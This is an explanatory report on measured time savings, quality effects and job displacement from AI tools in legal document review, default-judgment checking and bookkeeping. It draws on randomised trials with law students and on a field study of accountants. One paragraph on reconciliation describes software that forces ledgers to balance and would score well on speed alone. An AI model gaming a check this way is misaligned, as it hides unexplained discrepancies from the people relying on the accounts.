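# Automating legal and financial back-office work: measured returns and the evidence on displaced workers

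## What legal and financial back-office work is, and what has to be measured

Back-office work is the processing and support work that clients do not see. It includes reading and sorting case documents in a law firm, and handling payments and checking that new accounts comply with the rules in a bank. Accounting firms, and the finance departments of ordinary companies, do bookkeeping and reconciliation, which means comparing two records of the same money and explaining why they differ. Employers have automated parts of this work for decades. In the last few years they have begun to hand more of it to language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and two claims have followed: that the investment pays off, and that it puts clerks, paralegals and accountants out of work. No single number can settle both claims, though people often argue as if one could, usually the hours that a tool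 saves on some task.

### Two jobs, step by step

In a lawsuit between two companies, each side must hand over the documents that bear on the dispute, a stage that American lawyers call discovery and English lawyers call disclosure. One side's law firm might collect 40,000 emails and files from its client. Software removes the duplicates. Reviewers, who may be paralegals (trained legal staff who are not lawyers), junior lawyers or temporary staff, open the remaining documents one at a time. They decide whether each one is relevant and whether it is privileged, meaning that it records confidential legal advice and the client may withhold it. A more senior lawyer rereads a sample and overrules some of the decisions. Finally, someone lists the documents the client is withholding and sends the other relevant ones to the opposing side. Contract review before a company purchase works similarly,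 except that reviewers look for particular clauses, such as one that lets a supplier end the contract if the company's owner changes.

Suppose the first reading of 40,000 documents takes 800 hours, at 50 documents an hour, and the rest of the review takes 200. A tool that halves the reading time cuts the whole review from 1,000 hours to 600, a saving of 40%. Whenever a tool speeds up only part of a job, the percentage saved on the whole job is smaller than the percentage saved on that part. The tool probably also adds to the rereading, since someone has to check its decisions. Document review is also only part of what the staff do. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational profile *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* lists gathering and organising documents as one of eight duties, which also include investigating the facts of a case and helping lawyers during trials.

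A month-end close in a small company involves no lawyers and much less reading, but it too is a series of small decisions with a check at the end. The bookkeeper first categorises the month's transactions. A $400 payment to a hardware store could be a repair, stock for resale or the owner's private shopping, and each belongs in a different account. Next the bookkeeper reconciles the ledger, the company's master record, with the bank statement. Some differences are only timing, such as a customer's payment that was entered on the 31st but reached the bank on the 2nd. Others need a correction, as when the card processor has kept its fee and the ledger still shows the full sale. The bookkeeper enters the corrections and the accruals, which record a cost in the month it belongs to even if the bill has not arrived. The close ends with the reports, chiefly the balance sheet and the income statement.

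Most lines in an account reconciliation match quickly, and the effort goes into the few that do not. *OfficeTown* (2026), a paper on AI agents that do office work, includes a synthetic case in which an agent starts from 35 files and investigates three unexplained differences, in customer deposits, card clearing and vendor credits, that total $1,117.50. A good answer has to cite the records behind each explanation and leave open whatever the records do not support. Software that instead forced the accounts to agree would finish sooner, and a study that measured only the time taken to balance the ledger would count this as a gain.

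Accountants also separate entry from approval, to catch mistakes and make fraud harder. *AccountAgent* (2026), a design for an AI accounting assistant, keeps this separation by allowing no single role to both record and approve a transaction. So some checking remains even where a machine enters every transaction.

### Who does the work

The most detailed official count comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), an employer survey whose latest figures are for May 2025.

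| Occupation | US employees, May 2025 | Median hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Accountants and auditors | 1,449,500 | $40.23 |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,373,680 | $24.36 |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 392,880 | $30.24 |
| Tellers | 329,480 | $20.69 |
| Loan interviewers and clerks | 164,790 | $24.05 |
| Legal secretaries and administrative assistants | 156,280 | $26.72 |
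| New accounts clerks | 36,860 | $22.92 |
| Brokerage clerks | 35,940 | $31.61 |

Together these occupations employ about 3.9 million people, or 2.5% of the employees in the survey. That is only a rough guide to the size of the back office. Bank operations staff have no separate category, so the table gives the four closest occupations, including tellers, who spend the day serving customers. Many accountants also advise clients as well as keeping their books.

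The survey also leaves out the self-employed, which matters for bookkeeping, where many people work for themselves. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* uses a wider count and gives 1,532,400 jobs in 2025, nearly 159,000 more than the table. Figures from the two counts can't be compared directly to measure job growth. For example, the agency's paralegal profile gives 376,200 jobs in 2024 on the wider count, about 16,700 fewer than the 392,880 in the table, but that difference may not reflect real growth.

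### The tools

Employers have adopted five kinds of tool, roughly in this order. Rule-based software follows instructions that a person wrote in advance, such as recording any payment to the electricity company under utilities. Robotic process automation repeats a fixed series of clicks and entries, such as copying an invoice number from an email into the ledger, and tends to break when the screen changes. Many companies use it for data entry and reconciliation, according to CFO Dive. Document classifiers learn from examples, so lawyers mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant and the software sorts the rest. Language models can read and draft text without separate training for each task, and the same model can summarise a lease or suggest an account for a payment. Agents, now usually built on language models, carry out several steps. McGraw Hill's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future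 of Accounting* (2025) contrasts AI that responds to single prompts with AI that makes plans and acts on its own. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes a catalogue of 200 company agents, 69 of them for finance, including one that prepares accrual entries and one that clears open items in the ledger. Newer tools often include older ones. In *AccountAgent*, a language model interprets the documents and fixed-rule software does the calculations, so that the model cannot make up a figure.

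So "AI" may mean quite different things in different studies, and a firm that adopts an agent is often replacing older software as well as human effort. An agent that attempts every step may also get some of them wrong. Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, gave nine leading models realistic accounting tasks, and the best averaged 56.4% on the experts' grading criteria.

### The questions to ask

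Many figures on which occupations AI threatens are estimates of exposure, which is how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. Adoption is the actual use of AI by a worker or firm. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published in August 2026, combines five datasets to sort occupations into four levels of exposure, from low to very high. Two of the datasets are based on whether a language model could cut the time for a task by at least half. Two others draw on records of what people use Claude and Copilot for, but these do not directly show whether workers in a given occupation used AI. The agency warns that its categories are not forecasts of employment, pay, productivity or adoption. It also notes that the theoretical measures assume AI from mid-2023 or earlier, which is now very weak.

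So an exposure score cannot show that AI pays or that it costs jobs. For that there are six things to find out:

1. Is the task faster at equal quality? Task productivity is output per hour on one defined task. A clerk who codes 90 invoices an hour instead of 60 is 50% more productive, but saves only a third of the time. In general a productivity gain of g saves g/(1+g) of the time.
2. What does checking cost? The review cost is the cost of the people who check and correct what the machine produced. They are often more senior, and better paid, than the people whose time it saved.
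3. Does the freed time become money? Capacity freed is a number of hours. It turns into a cash saving only if the firm spends less or brings in more, and a law firm that bills by the hour may find that faster work brings in less.
4. Do jobs fall, and where? A firm can shed clerks while the occupation grows, or the reverse.
5. Is AI the cause? Weak demand, outsourcing and older software also reduce employment.
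6. What became of the workers? Some find similar work within weeks, and others take a pay cut or leave the labour force.

A gain on one measure does not imply a gain on another. *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) compares accountants who use generative AI with accountants who do not. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff* (Murray, 2025) reports that the AI users supported more clients a week and finalised monthly statements 7.5 days sooner, while keeping more detailed records. This suggests that they worked faster without a loss of quality. CFO Brew (2025) puts the gain in weekly clients at 55%, but adds that the number of unique clients did not differ significantly. The AI users dealt with more clients in a given week, but there is no clear sign that they had more clients altogether. A firm that treated the 55% as new business could therefore overestimate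 its revenue.

About 8.5% of the accountants' time moved from routine processing to other work. That is 3.4 hours in a 40-hour week, or about $137 at the median accountant's wage. Murray describes those hours as going to work such as client communication and quality assurance, so an employer still pays for them. That work may be worth its cost, and CFO Dive reports that the AI users logged more billable hours. None of this shows that clients paid for the extra hours or that any firm needed fewer accountants.

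The firms in the field data chose to use AI and may already have been better run than firms that did not, so their gains may not all come from AI. Choi and Xie planned an experiment with about 300 accountants, some with AI and some without, partly to address this problem.

Even where a task becomes faster and cheaper, employment may not change much, because new technology can change the mix of tasks in an occupation without changing demand for the occupation (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Employment Projections*, 2026). Technology has displaced jobs in the past, but usually more slowly than technologists expected (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025). I would not rely too heavily on this history. The agency's projections assume that technology will keep advancing at its historical pace, and the agency concedes that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster.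 People disagree about whether AI will progress that quickly. The history is a good reason not to assume sudden job losses, but it doesn't rule them out.

### Displacement, job cuts and hiring slowdowns

Counts of lost jobs need to distinguish between job cuts, displacement and hiring slowdowns, which news reports often treat as the same thing. A job cut is a post that an employer removes or says it will remove, whether by dismissing the holder, moving them elsewhere or not replacing them when they leave. Displacement occurs when a worker loses a job because the employer now gets the work done another way. A hiring slowdown is a fall in employment caused by recruiting fewer people, with no rise in dismissals.

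A job cut does not always mean that a worker was displaced or left unemployed. If a company loses its biggest customer and dismisses a clerk, it has cut a job but has not displaced anyone in this sense, because nobody does the clerk's old work by other means. If it automates the work and moves the clerk to customer service, it has also cut a job, but the clerk is still employed.

A harder case is when a clerk retires and the employer, having just bought an AI bookkeeping tool, decides not to hire a successor. This is a job cut because the employer has removed a post, but it is not displacement because the clerk left by choice. If the employer used the tool as a reason to push the clerk out early, it is displacement, but employment counts are the same in both cases. Many unfilled vacancies like this one make up a hiring slowdown. The person who loses out is whoever would have got the job,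 who most likely never finds out and won't appear in any record of dismissals.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of bookkeeping clerks will fall by 85,600 between 2025 and 2035, or about 8,600 a year. Over the same decade it expects about 144,100 openings a year, all of them to replace clerks who retire, change occupation or otherwise leave. If employers left about 6% of the vacated posts empty, the whole projected decline could happen without any dismissals. A researcher who looked for the effect of AI only in layoffs would then find nothing, even though the occupation was shrinking every year.

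## Measuring time and quality on legal tasks

Law has some of the best evidence on how much time AI saves, because law professors have run randomised trials with language models since 2023. In the trials that timed participants, people with AI finished most tasks in roughly 12% to 37% less time, and the quality of their work usually stayed about the same or improved. The same research also produced much larger figures, such as productivity gains of 130%, which are easy to mistake for time saved. Nearly all the participants were law students, and most of the tasks were drafting and analysis, so the results may not apply directly to a legal back office.

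### How a trial works

A randomised trial assigns the tool at random, which avoids the self-selection that makes the field data on accounting firms hard to interpret. With enough participants, the groups will be alike on average apart from access to the tool.

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, ran the first trial of this kind on legal analysis. (This is not the Choi of the accounting study.) They enrolled 60 students at the University of Minnesota Law School in the summer of 2023, and 59 finished. Another 22 dropped out, and the researchers replaced them from a waiting list. All the students watched about two hours of training videos on GPT-4, then the strongest general-purpose model on sale, before doing the same four tasks. The researchers randomly split them into two groups. One group used GPT-4 to draft a court complaint and a contract,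 and worked unaided on a section of an employee handbook and a client memo. The other group did the reverse, so each task had about 30 aided and 30 unaided attempts.

The students recorded their own time. The researchers paid them a flat fee, so nobody earned more by working slowly, and told them to act like junior lawyers with a cost-conscious client and to stop once they would be comfortable handing the work to a supervisor. Law firms that bill by the hour give their staff more incentive to spend longer on a task.

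One professor graded all the answers to a given task against a fixed rubric, without knowing who had written them, how long they had taken or whether GPT-4 had helped. Otherwise, a grader who expected AI to help might have marked the aided work more generously. The students did know when they had GPT-4, and some may have tried less hard without it. Choi and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since the students spent more time on the unaided tasks, but that would also happen if GPT-4 saved them time.

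### Results with GPT-4

| Task | Minutes without GPT-4 | Minutes with GPT-4 | Time saved | Change in grade (4.0 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court complaint | 161 | 122 | 24.1% | +0.17 |
| Contract | 70 | 48 | 32.1% | +0.24 |
| Employee handbook section | 37 | 29 | 21.1% | +0.07 |
| Client memo | 244 | 216 | 11.8% | −0.07 |

GPT-4 produced a statistically significant reduction in time on all four tasks. Quality improved significantly only on the contract, by about two thirds of the step from a B to a B+. The time savings averaged 22% across the tasks, but total time fell by 19%, from 512 to 415 minutes, because the longest task had the smallest percentage saving.

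These estimates are also fairly imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the complaint runs from 13 to 64 minutes saved, or 8% to 40% of the unaided time. Choi and colleagues accepted a small sample so they could use realistic tasks, which took each student nearly eight hours on average.

On the two tasks where GPT-4 was most useful, weaker students gained the most in quality, while the strongest gained little or nothing. Time savings were about the same for fast and slow workers. If that pattern holds in practice, a firm with very good staff should expect them to work faster with AI, but probably not to produce much better work.

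### Converting a productivity gain into time saved

The next large trial, reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), compared two newer tools. One was o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. The other was Vincent AI, a legal research product that looks up sources and bases its answers on them. Each of the 127 participants, all students from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan, did two assignments with o1-preview, two with Vincent AI and two with no AI. The assignments included a client email, a memo for a partner, a non-disclosure agreement and a persuasive letter, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*.

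An earlier version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reported productivity gains of 38% to 115% for Vincent AI and 34% to 140% for o1-preview. The published abstract gives a single range for both tools, 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks, which is the one to use. The experiment was the same, so presumably only the analysis changed. A 2025 working paper from Schwarcz and colleagues already gives the later range.

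None of these percentages is time saved. The formula from the previous section, g/(1+g), converts them as follows.

| Productivity gain | Time saved, if quality is equal |
|---|---|
| 34% | 25% |
| 38% | 28% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 115% | 53% |
| 130% | 57% |
| 140% | 58% |

Even the task with the largest published gain, 140%, would still take 43% of the old time.

Quality wasn't equal in this trial, though. *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, defines productivity as the overall quality score divided by the minutes taken, rather than as tasks per hour. Law professors scored each piece of work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism, and the overall score was the average. A student who took just as long but wrote a better memo would count as more productive. This is a reasonable measure,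 but an employer can't treat a gain on it as an equal saving in wages.

The students' actual minutes fell by much less than the table suggests. On five of the six assignments, they took 14% to 37% less time with Vincent AI and 12% to 28% less with o1-preview, according to LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025), which draws on the working paper. Quality rose on four assignments, by 8% to 15% with Vincent AI and 10% to 28% with o1-preview.

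Even together, these two effects can't account for the largest productivity gains. If o1-preview's best quality gain and best time saving, both 28%, had occurred on the same task, productivity would have risen by 1.28/0.72 − 1, or 78%, well short of 140%. The likely reason is that productivity was calculated for each student and then averaged, which gives a lot of weight to a few very fast finishers. Suppose two students each score 5 with or without AI, and each take 100 minutes without it. With AI, one takes 40 minutes and the other still takes 100. Average time falls by 30%, but average productivity rises by 75%, from 0.05 to 0.0875 points a minute, which the formula would convert to a time saving of 43%.

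The scoring scale affects the result too. A rise from 4 to 5 is a 25% improvement on a scale that starts at 1. If the same scale were numbered from 0 to 6, it would be a rise from 3 to 4, or 33%. The measured minutes, rather than the ratio, are the right basis for estimating how many hours a tool frees.

On that basis, the newer tools saved about as much time as GPT-4, and the clearest improvement was in quality. The two trials used different tasks, so this comparison is rough. Contract drafting was GPT-4's best task in 2023, but neither of the later tools improved the quality of the non-disclosure agreement. With only about 40 students per tool on each task, some of these differences are probably noise. The researchers had planned for 153 participants in the later trial. They registered it in December 2024, about six weeks after it ended, so the registration does little to rule out that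 they chose the outcome measures after seeing the data.

### What happened when students lost access to the AI

Time saved now could cost skill later, if people who lean on AI never learn the material. Nicholas Bednar and three colleagues, Schwarcz among them, tested this in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, which they posted in April 2026. They predicted that AI would do harm, and registered the prediction in advance. About 100 second- and third-year students at Minnesota took part, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the study, sets out the four stages:

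1. Students had up to 75 minutes to read five legal sources on an unfamiliar subject and write a memo stating the rule. Half of them used Gemini.
2. They answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without the sources or AI.
3. They had up to 60 minutes to apply the rule to a new set of facts, without AI but with their first memo to hand.
4. Everyone then spent up to 20 minutes revising the second memo with Gemini.

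In the first stage, the students with AI finished sooner and wrote memos that were 50% to 70% better, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. The same students also did better in the third stage, when nobody had AI, contrary to the researchers' prediction. That gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first memo. In an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz takes this to mean that AI had helped the students understand the law and that they retained that understanding.

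Another possible explanation is that the students, though they no longer had the AI, could still consult the memos it had helped them write, and better memos would have been more useful. Adjusting for the first memo doesn't separate the two explanations, since both work through its quality. The multiple-choice questions are a cleaner test because students answered them from memory. On these, the researchers report that early AI use did not reduce comprehension, which is reassuring but a weaker finding than an improvement.

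The last stage went less well. Students with weak drafts improved them with Gemini, but students with strong drafts often made theirs worse. Schwarcz speculates that tired students with 20 minutes left accepted rewording that blurred points they had made precisely. This possibility matters for any office that plans to use AI for a final polish. He also stresses that a three-hour experiment cannot show how years of heavy use would affect junior lawyers.

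### Access, training and use

Choi and colleagues and Bednar's team told students when to use AI. Employers more often buy licences and leave staff to decide. Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, tested the effect of access without such instructions. They gave 164 law students an exam on spotting the legal issues in a set of facts. One group had no AI, another could use a language model if they wished, and a third had the same option plus about ten minutes of training.

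Access to the model did not improve results by itself, and students who had it wrote shorter answers than students without AI. Only 26% of the students with access alone used the model. Training raised use to 41%, and the trained group scored 0.27 grade points higher than the untrained group, about a third of a letter grade.

Chen and Bao think that training worked mainly by getting more students to use the model, rather than by making users better at it, though they warn that their estimates are imprecise. If the whole gain came from the extra 15% of students who started using the model, each of them would have gained 0.27/0.15, or 1.8 grade points. That is nearly two letter grades, which seems implausibly large. So either the true effect of training is smaller than 0.27, or training also changed how the other students worked, perhaps by getting existing users to rely on the model for more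 of the exam. The finding that access alone did little seems more useful for employers. A firm that multiplies a trial's time saving by its number of licences assumes that every licence holder will use the tool as the trial's participants did.

The main field study of working legal staff also suggests that training helps. For *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2025) gave 91 legal-aid professionals, who work for people too poor to hire a lawyer, access to paid AI tools for one to two months. A random subset also got "concierge support", with office hours, personal help and examples from colleagues. Afterwards, 90% of participants reported that they were more productive, and 75% intended to keep using the tools, according to Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2026) in *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It*. In the supported group, 88% reported positive effects, compared with 62%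 of those with standard access, according to Law360's *Study sees promise for gen AI tools in closing justice gap*.

These are opinions, and nobody timed the work. The study randomly assigned only the support, so the 90% has no comparison group without AI. People also tend to speak well of a free tool, perhaps more so when someone has spent weeks helping them with it. The study is decent evidence that practitioners found uses for AI in document summaries, first drafts, preliminary research and translation, and that support made them happier with it, but it can't be used to estimate hours saved.

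### Trials closer to processing work

The trial closest to clerical processing is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, July 2026). American courts issue a default judgment when the defendant never responds, and this is the usual outcome in debt cases. In Los Angeles, only 6% of people sued over a debt respond. Court staff are supposed to check each request against a list of legal requirements, such as whether the debt is too old to claim and whether the papers prove who owns it, but they have about four minutes per case. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused.

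They then built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that marks each requirement as satisfied or not and quotes the passage it relied on. In the trial, 66 law students had 80 minutes of training and then checked 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without, in separate rooms. A website logged the time, so the timings don't depend on the students' own records. The answer key came from the majority verdict of three trained annotators, so nobody had to grade written answers.

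Students were 25.9% faster with the assistant, saving about 13 seconds per requirement, or a minute and a half on a case with seven requirements. Almost all of the clear savings came on requirements where the reviewer has to search through pages for a fact. Checking the date of the last payment took 34% less time. Checking that the papers included evidence of the original agreement, which is usually in one known place, took only 7% less time, and that difference was not statistically significant.

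Accuracy per requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points, but accuracy is a poor measure here because defects are rare. Of the 204 cases in the comparison, only six had a faulty record of who had owned the debt. Approving every case would have been 97% accurate on that requirement, compared with 93% for the aided students and 88% for the unaided ones. Recall, the share of real defects that the reviewer catches, is more informative. When the request asked for more money than the original complaint allowed, unaided students caught 61% of the defects and aided students 94%. For the debtor's address, recall fell from 68% to 63%, a difference of a single case. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are defective, also clearly improved. It rose on every requirement that had any defects, so the aided students raised fewer false alarms.

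Students using the assistant sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on cases that unaided students got right, but they caught most of its mistakes. The assistant could help court staff more or less than it helped the students. Students had ten minutes per case and an explicit checklist, which court staff do not have, and both probably made the unaided students more careful than real reviewers. But experienced staff may already know where to look, in which case they would save less time searching.

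Los Angeles handles up to 30,000 such requests a year. At four minutes each, they take 2,000 hours, or roughly one full-time job. A 26% saving would free only about 520 of those hours. The better reason for the court to use the tool is that the court would issue fewer wrong judgments.

The form of the help can matter as much as the model. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students legal complaints to read and assess. Highlighting by an AI model cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. One-sentence AI summaries made no difference to speed or quality, and students given both were slower than those given only highlighting. Two of the paper's four authors work at Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software, although the result for summaries does not favour a vendor. Nielsen and colleagues also describe an earlier test, by Norkute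 and others (2021), of two legally trained employees whose job was to check AI summaries of complaints. One kind of highlighting cut their time from 148 to 83 seconds per document, while another saved no time. Two people are too few to generalise from, but they were doing their ordinary work.

### The earlier case of document review

In the 2010s, lawyers used classifiers to automate part of document review. In a lawsuit, the classifier ranks documents by likely relevance, and reviewers read from the top of the list until a sample of the remaining documents contains almost nothing relevant.

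*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) compared software-assisted review with people reading every document, using results from a US government evaluation. The software-assisted teams read an average of 1.9% of the documents, yet found 77% of the relevant ones, against 59% for full manual review, with far fewer false alarms. Cormack's own team supplied some of the results, and the comparison used strong entries, so it shows what the method could do in expert hands. In a review of 40,000 documents, 1.9% is 760 documents, which would take about 15 hours to read at 50 an hour, compared with 800 hours for the full set.

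A saving of that size on one task reduces lawyers' total hours by a smaller proportion. Remus and Levy (2017), in *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, used lawyers' billing records to estimate the overall effect. They calculated that lawyers' hours would have fallen by about 13% if firms had adopted all the new legal technology of the time at once, or by about 2.5% a year if adoption had been spread over five years. The largest firms had already passed much of their document review to cheaper contract staff, outside suppliers and software. The remaining review took up only about 4% of their lawyers' time, so automating all of it could have saved no more than that.

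This estimate covers lawyers' hours with the technology of the mid-2010s, so it is not a forecast for language models, which can do far more. It also leaves out paralegals and contract reviewers, who were doing much of the reading. But the reasoning still applies. Estimating the effect on a whole firm from a trial requires knowing the share of working time that the task takes up, which trials do not measure.

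### What carries over to legal back offices

The main reason to expect larger gains than the trials found is the age of the tools. GPT-4 dates from 2023, o1-preview from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025. Choi's participants had to paste in text two or three pages at a time, and several complained that this slowed them down; current tools take whole files. The students also had only a few hours' practice, which is one reason Choi and colleagues call their results a lower bound. Evidence also suggests that models alone were producing high-quality legal explanations by the time of the later trials. In Salinas et al. (2026), law professors compared pairs of answers without knowing the source, and preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to other instructors' about 76% of the time.

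Better models don't necessarily save proportionally more time. However good the draft, a person must still spend some time reading the assignment, instructing the tool, and reading and correcting the result. This may be part of why o1-preview improved quality more clearly than speed. Saving much more time would probably require an agent to do the whole job, with a person reviewing only the doubtful cases. None of these trials tested that workflow.

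Quality gains will probably be smaller among experienced staff than among students, who have more room to improve. Time savings may carry over better, since they were about the same for fast and slow students in 2023. But those students all came from one selective law school, and none of the trials recruited working paralegals, so the evidence for paralegals is indirect.

The trials differ from back-office work most in the type of task. Complaints, memos and persuasive letters are junior lawyers' work, while the back office does more sorting, checking and extracting. The best guides to that work are the default-judgment and highlighting trials, which found time savings of 26% and 30%. If checking of this kind fills 30% of a paralegal's week and the 26% saving holds, the tool would save about 8% of the week, or roughly three hours out of 40, provided the paralegal uses it every time. This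 estimate already includes the time the paralegal spends checking the AI's answers, because the students' recorded times included their own checking. A supervisor's review would reduce the saving, since nobody in the trials had to approve the work before it went to a client.

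## Measuring time and quality in bookkeeping and financial operations

Bookkeeping has less randomised evidence than legal drafting. Nearly all the well-known figures in the most quoted study, by Choi and Xie, compare accountants who chose to use AI with accountants who did not. AI probably helps these accountants, but by much less than the headline 55%. Elsewhere in finance, a randomised trial found that AI cut the time spent reading documents by about a third but saved no time on a data task. Many of the other published figures come from companies that sell the software or have just bought it.

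### Choi and Xie's three sources

The first source is a survey. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Calculating AI’s impact on CPAs*, Choi and Xie asked 277 accountants to describe three consecutive working weeks, including clients seen, hours billed, time spent on each kind of task and use of AI. The second is a set of several hundred thousand transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms, obtained through a company that sells AI-based accounting software. The third is a pilot experiment in which the researchers randomly gave some participants AI assistance.

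| Result for accountants with AI | Source | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 55% more clients supported a week | Survey | Users and non-users |
| 21% more billable hours | Survey | Users and non-users |
| 8.5 percentage points less of the week on data entry | Survey | Extensive users and others |
| Books closed 7.5 days sooner | Firms' records | Users and non-users |
| 12% more accounts used in the ledger | Firms' records | Users and non-users |
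| Faster and more accurate categorising of transactions | Pilot experiment | Random assignment |

Only the last row rests on random assignment. Choi and Xie first planned, in their 2024 registration *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*, to answer all their questions with a randomised controlled trial. Their revised registration of April 2025 relies mainly on the software company's field data and adds the experiment as a check. Of the roughly 300 accountants in the revised plan, they meant to randomly assign 100, half of them to AI, and survey the other 200.

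Nine of the surveyed accountants worked for the partner company and almost all the rest used its software, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a blog post that quotes the working paper at length. So even the accountants who did not use AI mostly worked with fairly modern software, and the results may not apply to firms that still keep their books in spreadsheets.

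### What the survey figures mean

Accountants who take up AI early may work for better-run firms or be more ambitious than their colleagues. Heavy workloads may also have led them to try AI, rather than AI use leading to heavier workloads. Resourceful Finance Pro's *AI in Accounting* reports that about 38% of the accountants had built AI tools into their work, up from 23% a year earlier, and roughly 10% used them daily. The average accountant used them a few times a week, which seems unlikely to produce 55% more client work by itself.

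The 55% difference is in clients supported per week, which an accountant can increase without gaining a client. Suppose two accountants each have 12 clients. Over three weeks, the first supports four different clients a week, reaching each one once. The second uses AI and supports an average of 6.2 clients a week, 55% more, by returning to many of the same clients. Both still have 12 unique clients, which would fit the finding that the number of unique clients did not differ significantly. Clients may also want this more frequent contact if it means the accountant answers their questions sooner.

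A second explanation is statistical. "No significant difference" means the data could not rule out a difference of zero, and accountants' client lists vary so much that a survey of 277 people could easily miss a modest increase. Both explanations may be partly right.

Dividing by billable hours roughly corrects the 55% figure. If AI users supported 55% more clients a week but also billed 21% more hours, they supported 28% more clients per billable hour (1.55/1.21 = 1.28), which is a time saving of 22% per client. The calculation assumes that both averages describe the same accountants and that each client's weekly support involves the same amount of work. If AI users had shorter and more frequent contacts, the true gain is smaller.

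The shift away from data entry cannot easily explain the 21% rise in billable hours. It frees 3.4 hours in a 40-hour week (Choi and Xie give about 3.5). Even if an accountant billed none of the old data-entry time and all of the new work, 3.4 extra hours would be a 21% increase only for someone who had been billing about 16 hours a week. Anyone who had been billing more must have found the remaining hours elsewhere, perhaps by working longer, or else the users were already busier.

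Murray describes the 8.5 figure as 8.5% less time on routine processing, but in *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* it is 8.5 percentage points of the whole week. For an accountant who spends 16 hours a week on data entry, an 8.5% cut would save 1.4 hours, less than half of the roughly 3.5 hours Choi and Xie estimated.

### What the firms' records measure

Accountants in the field data took an average of about 21.6 days (two weeks plus about 7.6 days) to close a month's books. Closing 7.5 days sooner cuts that to about 14.1 days, a 35% reduction. One passage of the working paper describes AI users as "closing their books almost immediately after month-end", which leaves out the two weeks. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* is more accurate, quoting the researchers as finding that firms with AI finish almost within two weeks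 and others take over a week longer.

These are calendar days, which tell us little about labour. A set of accounts can sit untouched for a week while the bookkeeper waits for a supplier's bill or for the client to explain a payment. If software chases the client sooner, the books close earlier, but the bookkeeper may work just as many hours. An accountant may also finish the work in half the time and still have to wait for the same bill. Faster closing is valuable to a business that needs to notice a cash shortage early, but a 35% reduction in days doesn't show that working hours fell by 35%.

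Choi and Xie measured the 12% gain in ledger detail by counting how many different accounts a firm used to categorise its transactions. Murray explains that a bookkeeper might put everything under payroll, while the software might separate bonuses, benefits and meals. This makes the reports more informative if the entries are right, but the count would rise just as much if the software spread transactions across the wrong accounts. The pilot experiment measured quality more directly by comparing entries with a correct answer, and the participants with AI categorised transactions more accurately. This is the best evidence in the study that speed did not reduce quality, though it comes from a pilot and covers one simple task.

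### Experience and confidence scores

The software attaches a confidence score to each category it suggests. Experienced accountants tended to step in when the score was low. Less experienced ones were more likely to accept doubtful suggestions or underuse good ones, and they gained less, according to the passages of the study that CFO Dive quotes.

Suppose, as an invented example, that software categorises 1,000 transactions and gives each a confidence score. It is confident about 900 and gets 99% of them right, and it is unsure about 100 and gets 60% of them right. That leaves 9 errors in the first group and 40 in the second. An accountant who checks only the 100 doubtful entries can remove 40 of the 49 errors. Accepting everything would leave all 49 in the books, and rechecking everything would save very little time. The benefit therefore depends on how the accountant uses the scores and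 how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. If the software were equally confident about both, checking the low scores would be no better than checking at random.

Experienced accountants were also more selective about where they used AI. An increase of one standard deviation in experience (roughly the gap between an average accountant and a fairly senior one) was associated with 6% more use of AI for categorising transactions and 3% less for accruals. Tests of AI working alone suggest this was sensible. In Benchek and colleagues' accounting benchmark, the best model met about 59% of the grading criteria on data entry and reconciliation, and 51% on schedules and accruals.

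The trials with law students found the opposite pattern, with weaker students gaining most in quality. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomised experiment, also found that less educated workers gained more from AI. One possible explanation is that a model can help a weak writer simply by producing a better draft than they could, while a bookkeeper gains only by knowing which of the model's suggestions to reject. However, experience was not randomly assigned, and senior accountants may also have more authority to overrule the software, or clients with cleaner records. Even senior accountants probably miss some errors, since MIT Sloan reports that accountants tended to follow the AI's suggestions on uncertain transactions too.

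### Other financial processes

*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) describes a randomised experiment at the Central Bank of Ireland, which is the best-designed evidence on financial paperwork outside accounting firms. Participants worked on insurance material with or without generative AI. On a task about understanding documents, the AI group's completion time was 34% better and its quality score 17% higher. On a task about working with data, the AI group scored 12% lower and was no faster. Within each task, AI helped most on the simpler questions, and the unaided group tended to do better on the more complex ones.

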